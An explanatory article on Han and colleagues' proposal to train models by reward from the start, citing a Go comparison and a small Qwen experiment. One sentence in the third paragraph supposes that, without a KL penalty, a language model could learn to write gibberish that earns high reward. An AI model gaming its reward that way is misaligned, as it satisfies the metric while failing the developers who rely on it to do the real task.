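All these experiments begin with a model trained to predict text. Han and colleagues argue that this may be the wrong place to start. A model trained on "5 + 3 = 8" can lower its loss by learning that an equals sign usually follows the second number, without learning to add. They suspect that next-word training leaves models with shallow methods like this, and that later reward training can't easily replace them. They propose using reward from the beginning, so that a model has to discover methods that work.

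Their main precedent is the board game Go. DeepMind's AlphaGo first learned to imitate human players and then improved through reinforcement learning. Its successor, AlphaZero, learned only by playing against itself and became stronger. But AlphaZero differed from AlphaGo in other ways, so Han and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on a 9×9 board. One program learned only from reward. Another first imitated games by the top 100 players and then trained by reward, with a KL penalty for departing from what it had imitated.

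| Opponent of the program trained only by reward | Its win rate |
|---|---|
| Imitation only | 100% |
| Imitation, then reward with β = 0.1 | 66% |
| Imitation, then reward with β = 0.5 | 92% |

The penalty explains at least part of this result. Suppose human players choose a winning move only once in a thousand games, and every other move loses. With a reward of 1 for winning and 0 for losing, the formula raises the winning move's probability to 0.96 if β is 0.1, but only to 0.007 if β is 0.5. Han and colleagues accept that without a penalty, and with unlimited training, both programs could end up playing equally well. They doubt that developers could drop the penalty for language models, because a model might then learn to write gibberish that earns a high reward.

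Their language experiment used multiple-choice questions about which vectors are at right angles to each other. The starting point was a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters:

| Training | Accuracy on training questions | Accuracy on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original model | 88% | 89% |
| Reward only | 94% | 93% |
| Example answers, then reward | 100% | 80% |

The model first trained on example answers learned to give the answer immediately. It never wrote out the steps during reward training, so there was no good reasoning to reinforce. This supports the concern that imitation can make later exploration harder. But the best-performing model had also learned to predict text before the experiment began, so the harm came from further training on bare answers rather than from next-word training in general.

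Han and colleagues also suggest that a model would learn multiplication better from "3 × 4 = 4 + 4 + 4 = 12" than from "3 × 4 = 12". A next-word predictor can train on either text, so this part of their complaint is about the steps people leave out of their writing. They want to use reward mainly to generate those steps.

Training a language model from scratch by reward is difficult because an untrained model would almost never write a response that earned one. With a vocabulary of 40,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁶ possible responses of ten tokens. Han and colleagues propose starting with artificial tasks that use a much smaller vocabulary, then gradually moving to ordinary language. They leave open which tasks to use and whether the skills would transfer, and neither of their training experiments tests this.
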